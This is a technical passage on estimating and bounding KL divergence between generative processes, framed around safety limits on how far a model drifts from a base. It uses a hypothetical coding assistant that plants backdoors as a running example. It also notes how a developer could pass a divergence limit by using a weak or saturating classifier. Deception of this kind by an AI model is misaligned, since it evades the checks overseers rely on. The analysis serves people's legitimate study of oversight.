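With probability 1 − ε, Q₁ and Q₂ both draw from the same distribution M. The rest of the time, Q₁ outputs a text that is fairly common under P, while Q₂ outputs a text x* that P almost never produces. M produces neither text. With probability at least 1 − nε, a sample of n outputs comes entirely from M, and then the two processes give the same texts with the same scores. This nearly always happens when ε is far below 1/n.

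Let u be a number that the method's answer for Q₁ stays below 99 percent of the time. The answer for Q₂ must then also be below u nearly 99 percent of the time. But if we apply the data-processing inequality to the event that the output is x*, we get

KL(Q₂||P) ≥ ε log( 1/p(x*) ) − log 2.

Because there are infinitely many strings, some have arbitrarily small probability under P, so we can choose x* to make the right-hand side exceed u. The method is then wrong about Q₂ nearly every time. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because for any n we can choose a smaller ε and a less likely x*.

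This is a form of a classical theorem from Bahadur and Savage (1956), *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. They proved that if a distribution can be almost anything with a finite mean, then for any confidence interval with finite ends, there are distributions under which its chance of containing the mean is as close to zero as one likes. Tests do no better because, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, a sample can't be used to distinguish effectively between two possible values of the mean.

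Assuming a finite variance does not help if we don't know how large it is. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, build hard cases from a rare component with weight about log(1/δ)/n, where n is the number of samples and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 200 samples and 95 percent confidence, the component makes up about 1.5 percent of the population. On average, about three of the 200 samples come from it, but there is about a 5 percent chance that none do. The samples can then look as if they came from a well-behaved distribution with a small variance, even though the rare component contributes much of the true variance and shifts the mean.

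A real language model can limit how large this construction makes the divergence. With 10,000 samples and ε at one in a million, raising the divergence to 100 nats requires a text with a log probability of about −10^8 under P. At 10 nats per token, that text would be ten million tokens long, so a maximum length rules it out, provided the base gives no token an extremely small probability. An evaluator has to establish the length limit and the minimum token probability separately, since the sample doesn't reveal them. Top-p truncation of the base sets some token probabilities to zero, so a single discarded token in the output makes the divergence infinite.

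### The log N limit

The lower bound in the tails subsection relied on scoring outputs under P. If P is available only through samples, the number of samples needed to certify even a lower bound grows exponentially with the size of that bound. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, assume that we know Q completely and have N samples from P. They consider any method that, for every pair of distributions, returns a number no greater than KL(Q||P) with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that this number is at most log N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, however large the divergence is.

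The proof again uses a hidden component, but places it in the base. Define

P̃ = (1 − 1/N) P + (1/N) Q.

P̃ gives every output at least 1/N of its probability under Q, so no density ratio exceeds N, and KL(Q||P̃) is at most log N. A valid method applied to samples from P̃ therefore returns a number above log N with probability at most δ. But N draws from P̃ have at least a 1 in 4 chance of all coming from P, in which case they have the same distribution as N draws from P itself. If the method returned a number above log N with probability more than 4δ on samples from P, it would do so with probability more than δ on samples from P̃, contradicting its guarantee.

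A sample of 10,000 base outputs can therefore certify at most about 9.2 nats, and a million can certify 13.8. To prove in this way that a process has moved more than 20 nats, we would need 4.9 × 10^8 base outputs, the same number as in the table on reweighting. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for the case where both distributions are available only through samples, as with estimators that train a classifier to tell the two apart.

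The limit disappears if we can score outputs under P, because we can then tell how rare an output is without waiting for the base to produce it. Suppose 100 outputs of Q all have log ratios of 1,000, and the cap is also 1,000. The clipped bound then certifies a divergence of at least 847 nats, far more than log 100, which is about 4.6.

Without scores, even ordinary estimation fails in the worst case. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that the worst-case error is infinite even with only two possible outputs. We can't tell from a sample whether a base probability is 10^(−10) or 10^(−1000), but the divergence depends on the difference. The paper therefore assumes a known cap u on the density ratio. With S possible outputs, the number of base samples must then exceed the order of S·u/log S, which is infeasible if the outputs are whole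 texts.

### Assumptions that give an upper bound

With samples from Q and scores under both distributions, we can bound the divergence from above once we know something about the upper tail. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) notes that the classical one-sided bounds require not only nonnegative values but also a known maximum, a known limit on the variance, or some other condition on the tail.

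Suppose we sample 10,000 outputs of 1,000 tokens each and want 99 percent confidence, so δ = 0.01. For each output, we compute the Rao–Blackwellized estimate, the sum of the exact step divergences. Suppose we also know that no step divergence exceeds 20 nats, for example because the sampler never makes a token more than e^20 times as likely as the base does. Each estimate then lies between 0 and M = 20,000 nats.

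Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range. In the one-sided form given by Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, the true mean exceeds the sample average by at most

M √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here that is 20,000 × 0.0152, or about 303 nats. If the sample average is 5 nats, all we can certify is a divergence below 308. A margin of 1 nat would take 920 million samples, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n.

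The inequality is this loose because it allows for readings that are often close to 0 and often close to 20,000. If the readings in the sample vary much less than that, an empirical Bernstein bound can take advantage of it. Maurer and Pontil prove that, with V the sample variance, the margin is at most

√( 2V log(2/δ) / n ) + 7M log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

If the sample standard deviation is 3 nats, the first term is 0.1 nats and the second is 24.7, for a total of 24.8. The second term covers outputs that the sample may have missed, so it depends on the range and not on the observed variance. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a margin of 1 nat would take about 250,000 samples.

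No method that relies only on the range can do much better. Suppose both models start about one text in 2,170 with the same unusual token. Every step divergence after that token is 20 nats, and every step divergence in other texts is zero. The true divergence is then 9.2 nats, but in just over 1 percent of sets of 10,000 samples, no text starts with the token and every reading is zero. A method that certified less than 9.2 nats from 10,000 zeros would be wrong too often. By the same calculation, certifying 1 nat when every reading is zero requires at least 92,000 samples.

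A known limit on the standard deviation σ can give a much smaller margin and requires no maximum. For the plain average of n samples, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of σ/√(nδ), where δ is the chance of error. If σ is at most 3, 10,000 samples give a margin of 0.30 nats at 99 percent confidence. But the margin grows quickly as δ shrinks, reaching 30 nats at a one-in-a-million chance of error.

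The median-of-means estimator is better at high confidence. It splits the sample into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of these averages. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, show that with k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, the error is at most

σ √( 32 log(1/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof has two steps. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2σ/√(n/k) of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. For the median to be further away, at least half of the blocks have to be, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. At 99 percent confidence the margin is 0.36 nats, slightly worse than Chebyshev's. At one in a million it is only 0.63.

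| Method | What we must know | Margin, 99% confidence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Maximum of 20,000 | 303 |
| Empirical Bernstein, sample standard deviation 3 | Maximum of 20,000 | 24.8 |
| Chebyshev | σ at most 3 | 0.30 |
| Median of means | σ at most 3 | 0.36 |

The small margins at the bottom are valid only if the limit on σ comes from somewhere other than the sample. Suppose the standard deviation for typical texts is 3 nats. Adding the rare branch from the earlier example raises the true value to about 430 nats, but the estimate from a sample that misses the branch would still be about 3 nats.

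The median of means is especially risky if the assumed σ is too low, because the median is barely affected by unusual blocks. Suppose again that one output in a thousand has a log ratio of 1,000, so that these outputs contribute 1 nat to the divergence. If 10,000 samples are split into 37 blocks of about 270, about three quarters of the blocks will contain no such output. The median will almost always miss the full 1 nat, whereas the plain average would include about ten of these outputs. The theorem still holds, because the true σ is about 32 nats, which gives a margin of 3.8 nats, more than the 1 nat missed. But someone who assumed that σ was 3 nats would issue a false certificate.

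Guarantees are also possible under weaker assumptions, but the error bounds are looser. Lugosi and Mendelson cover infinite variance, but need a known limit on a lower moment. If that moment is of order 1.5, the error shrinks with the cube root of n instead of the square root. Hammouda and colleagues don't need a limit on σ, but they need a minimum value for a parameter α between 0 and 1, which is low if most of the variance comes from rare, extreme readings. Their interval is wider by a factor of 1/√α. They prove that α can't be learned from the data, because an interval that stays valid for a low α has to be wide even if the true α is high.

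All these calculations also assume that the evaluator fixed the number of samples in advance. An evaluator who checks the bound after every batch and stops when it looks good has many chances to be wrong. A confidence sequence solves this problem by providing a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) constructs them for heavy-tailed data, but the method again requires a moment bound known in advance.

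For language models, building a cap into the sampler is probably the most practical way to get a small margin. Limiting the divergence at each token gives a loose cap, because the maximum for the whole output is the limit times the number of tokens. A developer could instead limit the total for each output. The sampler adds up the exact step divergences as it generates, and if the next step would take the total above 100 nats, it uses the base's next-token probabilities from then on. Every reading is then between 0 and 100. With 10,000 samples and 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's margin falls from 303 nats to 1.5, and the empirical Bernstein margin falls to 0.2 if the sample standard deviation is 3. This method requires both next-token distributions at every step, so it doesn't work for a planner with an intractable density, although a known selection rule can sometimes provide a cap without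 any densities.

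## What can be estimated from samples alone?

Sometimes we cannot compute an output's probability under either distribution, as when we compare a planner that keeps revising its moves with human players. We then have only n samples from Q and m samples from P.

The log N limit from the previous section still restricts what these samples can certify. Estimates can exceed that limit, but only under assumptions about the distributions, such as smooth densities or a log density ratio with a simple form.

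### Nearest neighbours

Suppose the outputs are points in a d-dimensional space. For each sample x_i from Q, let ε_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other samples from Q, and let ν_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the samples from P. The k-nearest-neighbour estimate of KL(Q||P) is

(d/n) Σ log( ν_i/ε_i ) + log( m/(n − 1) ).

If Q is denser than P around x_i, Q's samples lie closer to it than P's, so ν_i is larger than ε_i and the term is positive. In two dimensions, a point with ε_i = 0.1 and ν_i = 0.3 has an estimated log density ratio of 2 log 3, or 2.20 nats, when the two samples are about the same size.

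The formula is the average log ratio of two density estimates, as Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, explain. A ball of radius ε_i around x_i contains k of the other n − 1 samples from Q, so its probability under Q is about k/(n − 1). Dividing by the volume of the ball, which is a constant c times ε_i^d, gives an estimate of q(x_i). The same steps with ν_i and the m samples from P give an estimate of p(x_i):

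q(x_i) ≈ k / ( (n − 1) c ε_i^d ),  p(x_i) ≈ k / ( m c ν_i^d ).

Both k and c cancel in the ratio. With a small fixed k, each density estimate stays noisy no matter how many samples we collect. For k = 3, this noise makes the logarithm of each estimate about 0.18 too high on average, but this excess also cancels because it is the same for both estimates.

### The curse of dimension

The argument depends on the density being nearly constant inside each ball, which requires small balls, but in high dimensions the balls can't be small. If outputs are uniform on a cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that contains one in 10,000 of them has sides of 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.40 in ten and 0.91 in a hundred. In high dimensions, an output's nearest neighbour is therefore almost as far away as the other outputs.

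Zhao and Lai work out how quickly the error shrinks. Let N be the smaller of the two sample sizes. For smooth densities with tails like those of a normal distribution, the bias shrinks roughly as N^(−2/(d+2)). For densities that drop abruptly to zero at an edge, it shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), because balls near the edge stick out into empty space. The random scatter shrinks as N^(−1/2) if the density ratio is bounded. Zhao and Lai also prove that no other method can do much better across all distributions of either kind, so a cleverer estimator won't help without further assumptions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, these rates imply the following costs:

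| Dimensions | Times more samples to halve the error, smooth densities | Times more samples, densities with edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 6.7 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The simulations agree with the theory for densities with edges, but cover only one to three dimensions. For two normal distributions with different means, whose density ratio is unbounded, the variance shrank more slowly than 1/N, and the gap grew with the dimension.

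A simple case shows how the estimate goes wrong in high dimensions. Let Q and P be normal distributions with unit variance in every direction and means a distance s apart. The divergence is s²/2 in any dimension. If d is very large, nearly all pairs of samples from Q are about √(2d) apart, and nearly all pairs with one sample from each distribution are about √(2d + s²) apart. The estimate is therefore close to

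(d/2) log( 1 + s²/(2d) ) ≈ s²/4,

which is half the true value. With 1,000 dimensions and a true divergence of 10 nats, 10,000 samples from each distribution would give an estimate of about 5. Experiments on image data in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) found the same direction of error: the estimator was reliable between about 6 and 15 dimensions and increasingly too low beyond that.

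Real data often lies on a surface with fewer dimensions than the data has coordinates. *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation* (Singh and Póczos, 2016) proves that in a closely related problem, estimating the entropy of a single distribution, the error depends on the dimension of this surface, called the intrinsic dimension. This helps only if we know the intrinsic dimension, because d multiplies the whole sum in the divergence formula. If the data has 768 coordinates but lies on a ten-dimensional surface, using d = 768 makes the estimate about 77 times too high.

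### Kernel densities and counts

A kernel density estimate places a smooth bump, usually a normal density, on every sample and averages the bumps. To estimate KL(Q||P), we can do this for both sets of samples and average the log ratio of the two estimates over the samples from Q. The result depends heavily on the bump width, h. If a sample from Q is a distance r from the nearest sample from P and much further from the others, the estimate of log p there includes a term of about −r²/(2h²). For r = 3, that term is −18 with h = 0.5 and −72 with h = 0.25. Samples like this contribute most to KL(Q||P), so the estimate may reflect the choice of h more than the data.

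Kernel methods also perform worse in high dimensions. According to Singh and Póczos, the versions that correct for the edges of the support have strong guarantees, but they require knowing the support in advance and sometimes need computationally intensive numerical integration. For n samples in d dimensions, the most accurate method they review takes time proportional to 2^d n³, compared with d n² for nearest neighbours.

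For discrete outputs such as text, the obvious alternative is to count how often each output appears. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) note in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that the estimate is infinite whenever an output appears among the samples from Q but not among those from P. Their simplest remedy is to add a small constant to every count for P. This fails for whole texts because there are far more possible texts than samples. Suppose there are S possible texts, we draw n from each distribution, no text appears twice, and the added constant is 1. The estimate is then log(1 + S/n), even if Q and P are identical.

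### Running these methods on embeddings

Evaluators can convert each text to a vector with an embedding model, a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together, and apply a nearest-neighbour divergence estimator to the vectors. This estimates the divergence between the two distributions of vectors, which by the data-processing inequality is at most the divergence between the text distributions and may be much lower. If a program with a backdoor gets almost the same vector as the program without it, the estimator would need an extremely dense sample to tell them apart.

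The estimator adds its own error. It tends to underestimate in high dimensions, but it can also overestimate. If a process repeats one text more than k times, those copies have ε_i = 0, and the estimate is infinite unless P repeats the text too. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the divergence between texts. Compressing the vectors to about ten dimensions makes the estimator more reliable, but may discard the differences the evaluator cares about.

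### Classifiers

A different approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart. Label equal numbers of samples from Q and P, and let c(x) be the probability the classifier gives that x came from Q. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier has

c(x) = q(x) / ( q(x) + p(x) ),  so  log( c(x)/(1 − c(x)) ) = log( q(x)/p(x) ).

The ideal classifier's log odds are exactly the log density ratio, even though nobody has computed either density. In the three-output example, where Q gives A a probability of 0.5 and P gives it 0.2, the classifier gives A a 71.4 percent chance of coming from Q. The odds are 2.5 and their logarithm is 0.916, as in the first section's table. Averaging the log odds over new samples from Q estimates KL(Q||P).

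If the classes are unbalanced, the odds need a correction for the class proportions, as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) notes. With nine samples from P for each one from Q, the ideal odds for A fall to 0.278, and multiplying them by nine restores 2.5. The correction is exact only for an ideal classifier. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites simulations in which classifier ratios were severely biased when the sample sizes were unequal or the distributions overlapped poorly.

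Classifiers don't need a distance between outputs, and a neural network can learn which features matter, so they can handle high-dimensional data much better than nearest neighbours. But a real classifier isn't ideal, and its average log odds can be above or below the true divergence. For example, adding 1 to all its log odds would raise the estimate by 1 nat.

### Why the bound is on the wrong side

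A small change turns any classifier's output into a bound. Let T(x) be any function of the output, such as a classifier's log odds, and let Z be the mean of e^T under P. If Z is finite, then P_T(x) = p(x) e^T(x) / Z is a probability distribution. Splitting the log ratio in two gives

KL(Q||P) = E_Q( log q(x)/P_T(x) ) + E_Q( log P_T(x)/p(x) )
= KL(Q||P_T) + E_Q(T) − log Z.

The first term can't be negative, so

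KL(Q||P) ≥ E_Q(T) − log E_P(e^T).

The Donsker–Varadhan bound is KL(Q||P) ≥ E_Q[T] − log E_P[e^T], for any function T for which both expectations are finite. The gap is KL(Q||P_T), where P_T is P reweighted by e^T and normalized. It is zero only if T equals the log density ratio log(q/p) plus a constant. Training a network T to maximize the right-hand side therefore brings the bound closer to the divergence from below.

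A safety limit needs an upper bound, and this estimate gives only a lower bound. A low value may mean that Q is close to P, or only that the classifier is too small, badly trained or unable to detect the relevant feature. In the three-output example, a classifier that can't distinguish outputs A and B gives at most 0.193 nats instead of 0.275. A classifier that has learned nothing gives zero for any process. A developer who wants to pass a limit would therefore have an incentive to use a weak classifier.

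When the Donsker–Varadhan lower bound is estimated from finite samples, the estimate is too high on average, because the bound subtracts the logarithm of a sample mean, which is too low on average. For example, the coding assistant that puts backdoors into half of its programs instead of one in a thousand has a divergence of 2.76 nats. Suppose T is the exact log ratio and we know the average over Q exactly. About 90 percent of samples of 100 programs from P contain no backdoor, and the estimate is then 3.45 nats. The mean estimate over all samples of 100 programs is 3.22 nats.

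Replacing log Z with Z − 1, which is never smaller, avoids this bias. If we fix T before drawing the test samples, the mean of the estimate is then at most KL(Q||P), so a trained classifier gives a lower bound in expectation. A single estimate can still be too high. In the backdoor example, the estimate would be 3.26 nats about 90 percent of the time and negative otherwise.

### The density chasm

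Classifiers can also estimate the density ratio poorly when Q and P are far apart, even if they separate the samples almost perfectly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. Suppose the true log odds of an output are 50 and the classifier gives 10. Its training loss on that output is only log(1 + e^(−10)), or about 0.00005, so training does little to correct the error.

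The paper demonstrates the problem with two normal distributions that have the same mean but standard deviations of one millionth and 1. The divergence is 13.3 nats. The classifier had one adjustable parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly, yet with 10,000 samples the best-fitting parameter was far from the correct value. Over the range tested, increasing the number of samples exponentially reduced the error only linearly. Across the paper's experiments, estimates from a single classifier usually worked below about 20 nats and were often severely inaccurate above that.

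Rare outputs can create the same difficulty even when the average divergence is low. In the earlier example, one output in a thousand has a log ratio of 1,000 nats, which adds 1 nat to the divergence. Even if the sample includes some of these outputs, a classifier might give them log odds of only 20, so they would contribute only 0.02 nats to the estimate.

A flexible network can also err upward, because nothing stops it from giving extreme log odds to samples it finds easy to separate. Ghimire, Masoomi and Dy (2021), in *Reliable Estimation of KL Divergence using a Discriminator*, blame the instability on networks that are free to represent overly complex functions. They restrict the log odds to a space of smooth functions defined by a kernel (a measure of similarity between points), and add a penalty on the size of the function in that space. With 5,000 samples from each of two normal distributions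 in two dimensions, they compared this network with an ordinary one over 30 runs:

| True divergence (nats) | Error, ordinary network | Error, constrained network | Variance, ordinary | Variance, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 13.8 | 5.8 | 1.07 | 223 | 4.4 |
| 38.3 | 60.6 | 9.7 | 3,521 | 33 |

The improvement is large, but an error of 9.7 nats at a divergence of 38.3 nats is still about a quarter of the true value. Increasing the penalty kept lowering the variance, but the bias first fell and then rose. Ghimire and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained function's sample average is likely to be from its true average. The bound does not limit the difference between that function and the log density ratio, so it can't certify the divergence.

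### Crossing the chasm in steps

The remedy of Rhodes and colleagues is to insert intermediate distributions M_1, …, M_K between Q and P and write the ratio as a product:

q/p = (q/m_1) × (m_1/m_2) × … × (m_K/p).

Neighbouring distributions in the sequence from Q to P are close enough to be hard to tell apart, so a classifier trained to separate them must learn their density ratio well. The sum of all the classifiers' log odds estimates the log density ratio between Q and P. The method requires samples from the intermediate distributions, but not their densities. For continuous data, an intermediate sample is √(1 − α²) x + α y, where x is drawn from Q, y is drawn from P, and α rises from 0 to 1 along the sequence. For discrete data, it is x with some coordinates replaced by those of y.

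On the problem with two very different standard deviations, this telescoping method was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. It also gave accurate estimates up to 80 nats for normal distributions in 320 dimensions. It gave good estimates at about 35 nats on grids of handwritten characters, which Rhodes and colleagues treated as discrete variables.

The weakness is that all the classifiers have to score the same samples from Q, although most were trained on samples from other distributions. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but did not find that it caused problems. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, show that it can. For two narrow, well-separated normal distributions, each classifier was accurate on its own training distribution but inaccurate on samples from the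 original two. Small errors also add up. If 30 classifiers each give an estimate that is 0.3 nats too low, the total is 9 nats too low. Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024), in *Classification Diffusion Models*, found that telescoping could learn the distribution of handwritten digits but not that of small colour photographs. They attribute this to both the mismatch and the accumulated errors.

Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to decide which of the K + 2 distributions a sample came from. It computes a score for each distribution and applies a softmax. With balanced classes, the difference between the scores for Q and P is the log density ratio, and for an ideal classifier this holds wherever any of the distributions has positive density. Training and evaluation therefore cover the same region. The intermediate distributions don't have to form a chain, and in one dimension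 a single wide distribution that overlaps both Q and P was enough. The results for normal distributions, in nats, were:

| Dimensions | True divergence | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200.3 | 21.7 | 136.1 | 203.3 |
| 1 | 355.8 | 20.2 | 208.1 | 360.4 |
| 40 | 100 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 120.0 |
| 160 | 136 | 24.9 | 69.3 | 133.6 |
| 320 | 80 | 23.5 | 72.9 | 87.8 |
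| 320 | 240 | 24.9 | 100.2 | 217.1 |

The single classifier's estimate stayed between 20 and 30 nats whether the true divergence was 80 or 356 nats. A process judged by this estimate could therefore meet a 30-nat limit no matter how far it had diverged from the base distribution.

The log N limit applies to guarantees, so the multinomial results do not break it, even though Srivastava and colleagues got about the same one-dimensional estimates with only 1,000 samples, for which log N is 6.9. Their estimates depend on an assumption about the form of the log ratio. The scores were quadratic functions of the output, which is exactly the form of the log ratio between two normal distributions. Once the few coefficients have been estimated from the samples, the formula gives the ratio even in regions where P has no samples. The method was fairly robust when that form was only approximately right.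 With heavier-tailed distributions, it gave 49.0 nats for a true value of 51.3 and 113.5 for a true value of 103.1. However, no comparably simple form is known for texts or plans. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bounds on the error and that estimates may be too high or too low.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work replaces the chain with a continuous path of distributions p_t, which starts at P when t = 0 and ends at Q when t = 1. The log density ratio is then an integral along the path:

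log( q(x)/p(x) ) = ∫ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

A network learns the derivative, called the time score, from samples along the path. Computing the integral numerically can take dozens of network evaluations per output. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, approximate the time score by a weighted sum of fixed functions of t whose integrals have exact formulas, so a single evaluation gives all the weights. On tabular data this was up to 68 times faster than methods that needed 75 evaluations, with competitive accuracy. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) also avoids numerical integration. The theory of Chen and colleagues assumes that the density never falls below some positive constant along the path, so it doesn't cover outputs that are extremely rare under P, which matter most for a safety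 limit.

Another option is to estimate the relative density ratio, which compares Q with an equal mixture of Q and P and so never exceeds 2. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* reports that estimates of this ratio are generally robust to poor overlap between Q and P. However, once an outcome is much rarer under P than under Q, the ratio barely changes if the outcome becomes rarer still under P. For example, if the backdoor rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a million under P but stays at one half under Q, KL(Q||P) rises from 2.76 to 6.21 nats, while the KL divergence of Q from the mixture rises only from 0.143 to 0.144 nats.

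*Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of determining which of two base distributions, P_0 or P_1, is closer to Q. The average of log p_0(x)/p_1(x) over Q equals KL(Q||P_1) − KL(Q||P_0), which is positive when P_0 is closer. Estimators usually learn the ratio along a path between P_0 and P_1 that may never come near Q. Amalanshu and colleagues instead use a path that passes through Q. They tested this on vectors derived from images and encyclopedia articles and on 20-step trajectories of a simulated pendulum, using models with computable densities to check the answers. The change reduced the average error for most methods, though some combinations got worse.

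They also derive limits on confidence intervals for this difference. In one theorem, the width is at least KL(Q||P_0) + KL(Q||P_1) − 2 log N with high probability when both base densities are known and we have N samples from Q. This can't be right as stated, because if the two base densities never differ by more than a factor of 10, the difference always lies between −2.30 and 2.30 nats, however large the two divergences are. The bound does follow from the log N argument if we instead know Q and have only N samples from each base distribution. With 10,000 samples from each and both divergences equal to 20 nats, an interval valid for every pair of base distributions would usually have to be at least 21.6 nats wide.

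## How can diffusion, flow and latent-variable generators be compared without likelihoods?

Many generators build an output through hidden intermediate states. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, usually adding a little fresh noise each time. A masked diffusion language model starts from fully masked text and fills in a few tokens at a time. A latent-variable generator draws a hidden vector and decodes it. In each case q(x) is intractable because many hidden paths can lead to the same output x, as with the planner that rewrites its drafts. But the probability of a single path is the product of its step probabilities, which the generator computes as it runs.

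### Comparing whole paths

Let u be the hidden part of a path and x the output. The chain rule splits the divergence between the two samplers' paths into two parts:

KL(paths) = KL(Q||P) + E( KL( q(u | x) || p(u | x) ) ).

The last term can't be negative, so the divergence between paths is at least the divergence between outputs, and the last term is the gap between them. *Minimum-Excess-Work Guidance* (2025) uses this split for diffusion models.

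The path divergence is easy to compute because we can apply the chain rule again, this time in the order of generation, and add up the step divergences. In a typical diffusion sampler, each new state is normally distributed around a mean that the network predicts. If both samplers add noise with variance σ² to every coordinate, a step's divergence is the squared distance between the two means divided by 2σ². Therefore

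KL(Q||P) ≤ Σ E( ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² / (2σ²) ), summed over steps, with the states drawn from Q.

An evaluator runs Q, gives every intermediate state to both networks and adds up the squared differences between their predicted means. If there are 50 steps and the means always differ by 0.1 standard deviations, each step contributes 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats, so the output divergence is at most 0.25 nats. This bound is certified without any samples if the sampler enforces 0.1 as a maximum, but is only an estimate if 0.1 is what the evaluator observed.

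The 0.1 is the distance between whole states. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and if each differed by 0.1 standard deviations, the bound would be 768 nats.

The path bound can be exact or very loose. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero, and each of 50 steps adds a normally distributed amount with variance 1. If each step's mean is 0.1 higher under Q than under P, the final means differ by 5 and the final variance is 50. The output divergence is then 5²/(2 × 50) = 0.25, the same as the bound. If Q's step means are alternately 0.1 higher and 0.1 lower than P's, the outputs have identical distributions, but the bound is still 0.25. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026) improves on the path bound for the error of a trained diffusion model.

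When the steps become infinitely short, the sum becomes an integral. Let f and g be the drifts of Q and P, the rates at which they move the state on average. Over a short time h, the means differ by (f − g)h and the noise has variance σ²h, so the step divergence is ‖f − g‖²h/(2σ²). Adding these up gives

KL(Q||P) ≤ E( ½ ∫ ‖f − g‖²/σ² dt ).

This bound follows from Girsanov's theorem, which compares two processes with the same starting distribution and the same noise (*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, 2026). *Align Your Steps* (2024) derives the bound for drifts that depend on the whole path so far, so the bound also covers samplers that reuse earlier steps.

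Even small departures from the equal-noise requirement add up. If the standard deviation of Q's noise is 1 percent higher than that of P's, each coordinate adds about 0.0001 nats per step. For the small image and 50 steps, the total is about 15 nats even if the means agree exactly, and it grows without limit as the steps get shorter.

### Deterministic flows

A flow sampler draws a random starting point and then follows a velocity field without adding noise. The formula above divides by σ², and *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) derives it only for non-zero noise. With σ = 0, the path divergence is infinite wherever the velocities differ, because P cannot follow Q's path exactly. The output distributions can still be close. If both samplers start from a standard normal distribution and Q moves every point 0.1 further than P, the output divergence is only 0.005 nats.

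A low training error does not by itself show that a generator is close to its target. According to *GenSBI* (2026), a software library paper, the usual training loss for flows bounds the divergence from the target only under smoothness conditions that are difficult to verify. *A Unified Kullback–Leibler Divergence Analysis of Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that velocity errors accumulate undamped along a deterministic flow.

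However, without noise only one path leads to each output, so we can calculate the density by a change of variables. A short step of length h moves x to x + h·v(x), where v is the velocity. It multiplies small volumes by about 1 + h·tr J, where J is the matrix of derivatives of v and tr J, its trace, is the sum of its diagonal entries. The same probability now fills a larger volume, so the log density falls by h·tr J. Over the whole flow,

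log q(x) = log q₀(x₀) − ∫ tr J dt,

where q₀ is the starting density and x₀ is the point we reach by running the flow backwards from x. Repeating this with P's velocity field gives log p(x), and we can then average the log ratios as usual.

The trace takes the most computation. Calculating it exactly requires about one derivative pass through the network per coordinate. A stochastic estimate requires only one pass, to compute eᵀJe for a vector e of random signs, +1 or −1. The terms from the off-diagonal entries of J cancel on average, so the mean is tr J. For a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the estimate is 3 or 1 with equal probability, and the trace is 2. This noise does not bias k1, because the log density is linear in the trace, but it does bias k3, which exponentiates the log ratio.

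A likelihood calculation can also score the wrong sampler. The formula describes a continuous flow, but a real sampler takes a limited number of steps, which *GenSBI* warns can consistently produce too little variation. For diffusion models that add noise, likelihoods are commonly computed from a deterministic flow that would have the same output distribution if the network were perfect. *Closing the ODE-SDE gap in score-based diffusion models through the Fokker-Planck equation* (2023) studies how far the two distributions differ when the network is imperfect, and cites findings that the standard training objective does not adequately control the flow's error.

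Conversely, one can add noise to a flow. *GenSBI* includes two solvers that do this without retraining the network. If both samplers use the same noise, the path bound applies, but only to the noisy versions.

### Evidence bounds for masked diffusion language models

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) treats partly masked texts as the hidden states of a masked diffusion model, which gives a simple lower bound on a text's log probability, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). To estimate it, we pick a random t between 0 and 1, mask each token with probability t, add up the logprobs the model gives to the correct tokens at the masked positions, and divide by t. The ELBO is the average of this result over many maskings. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports that an accurate estimate takes at least 256 evaluations, compared with one pass for an ordinary language model.

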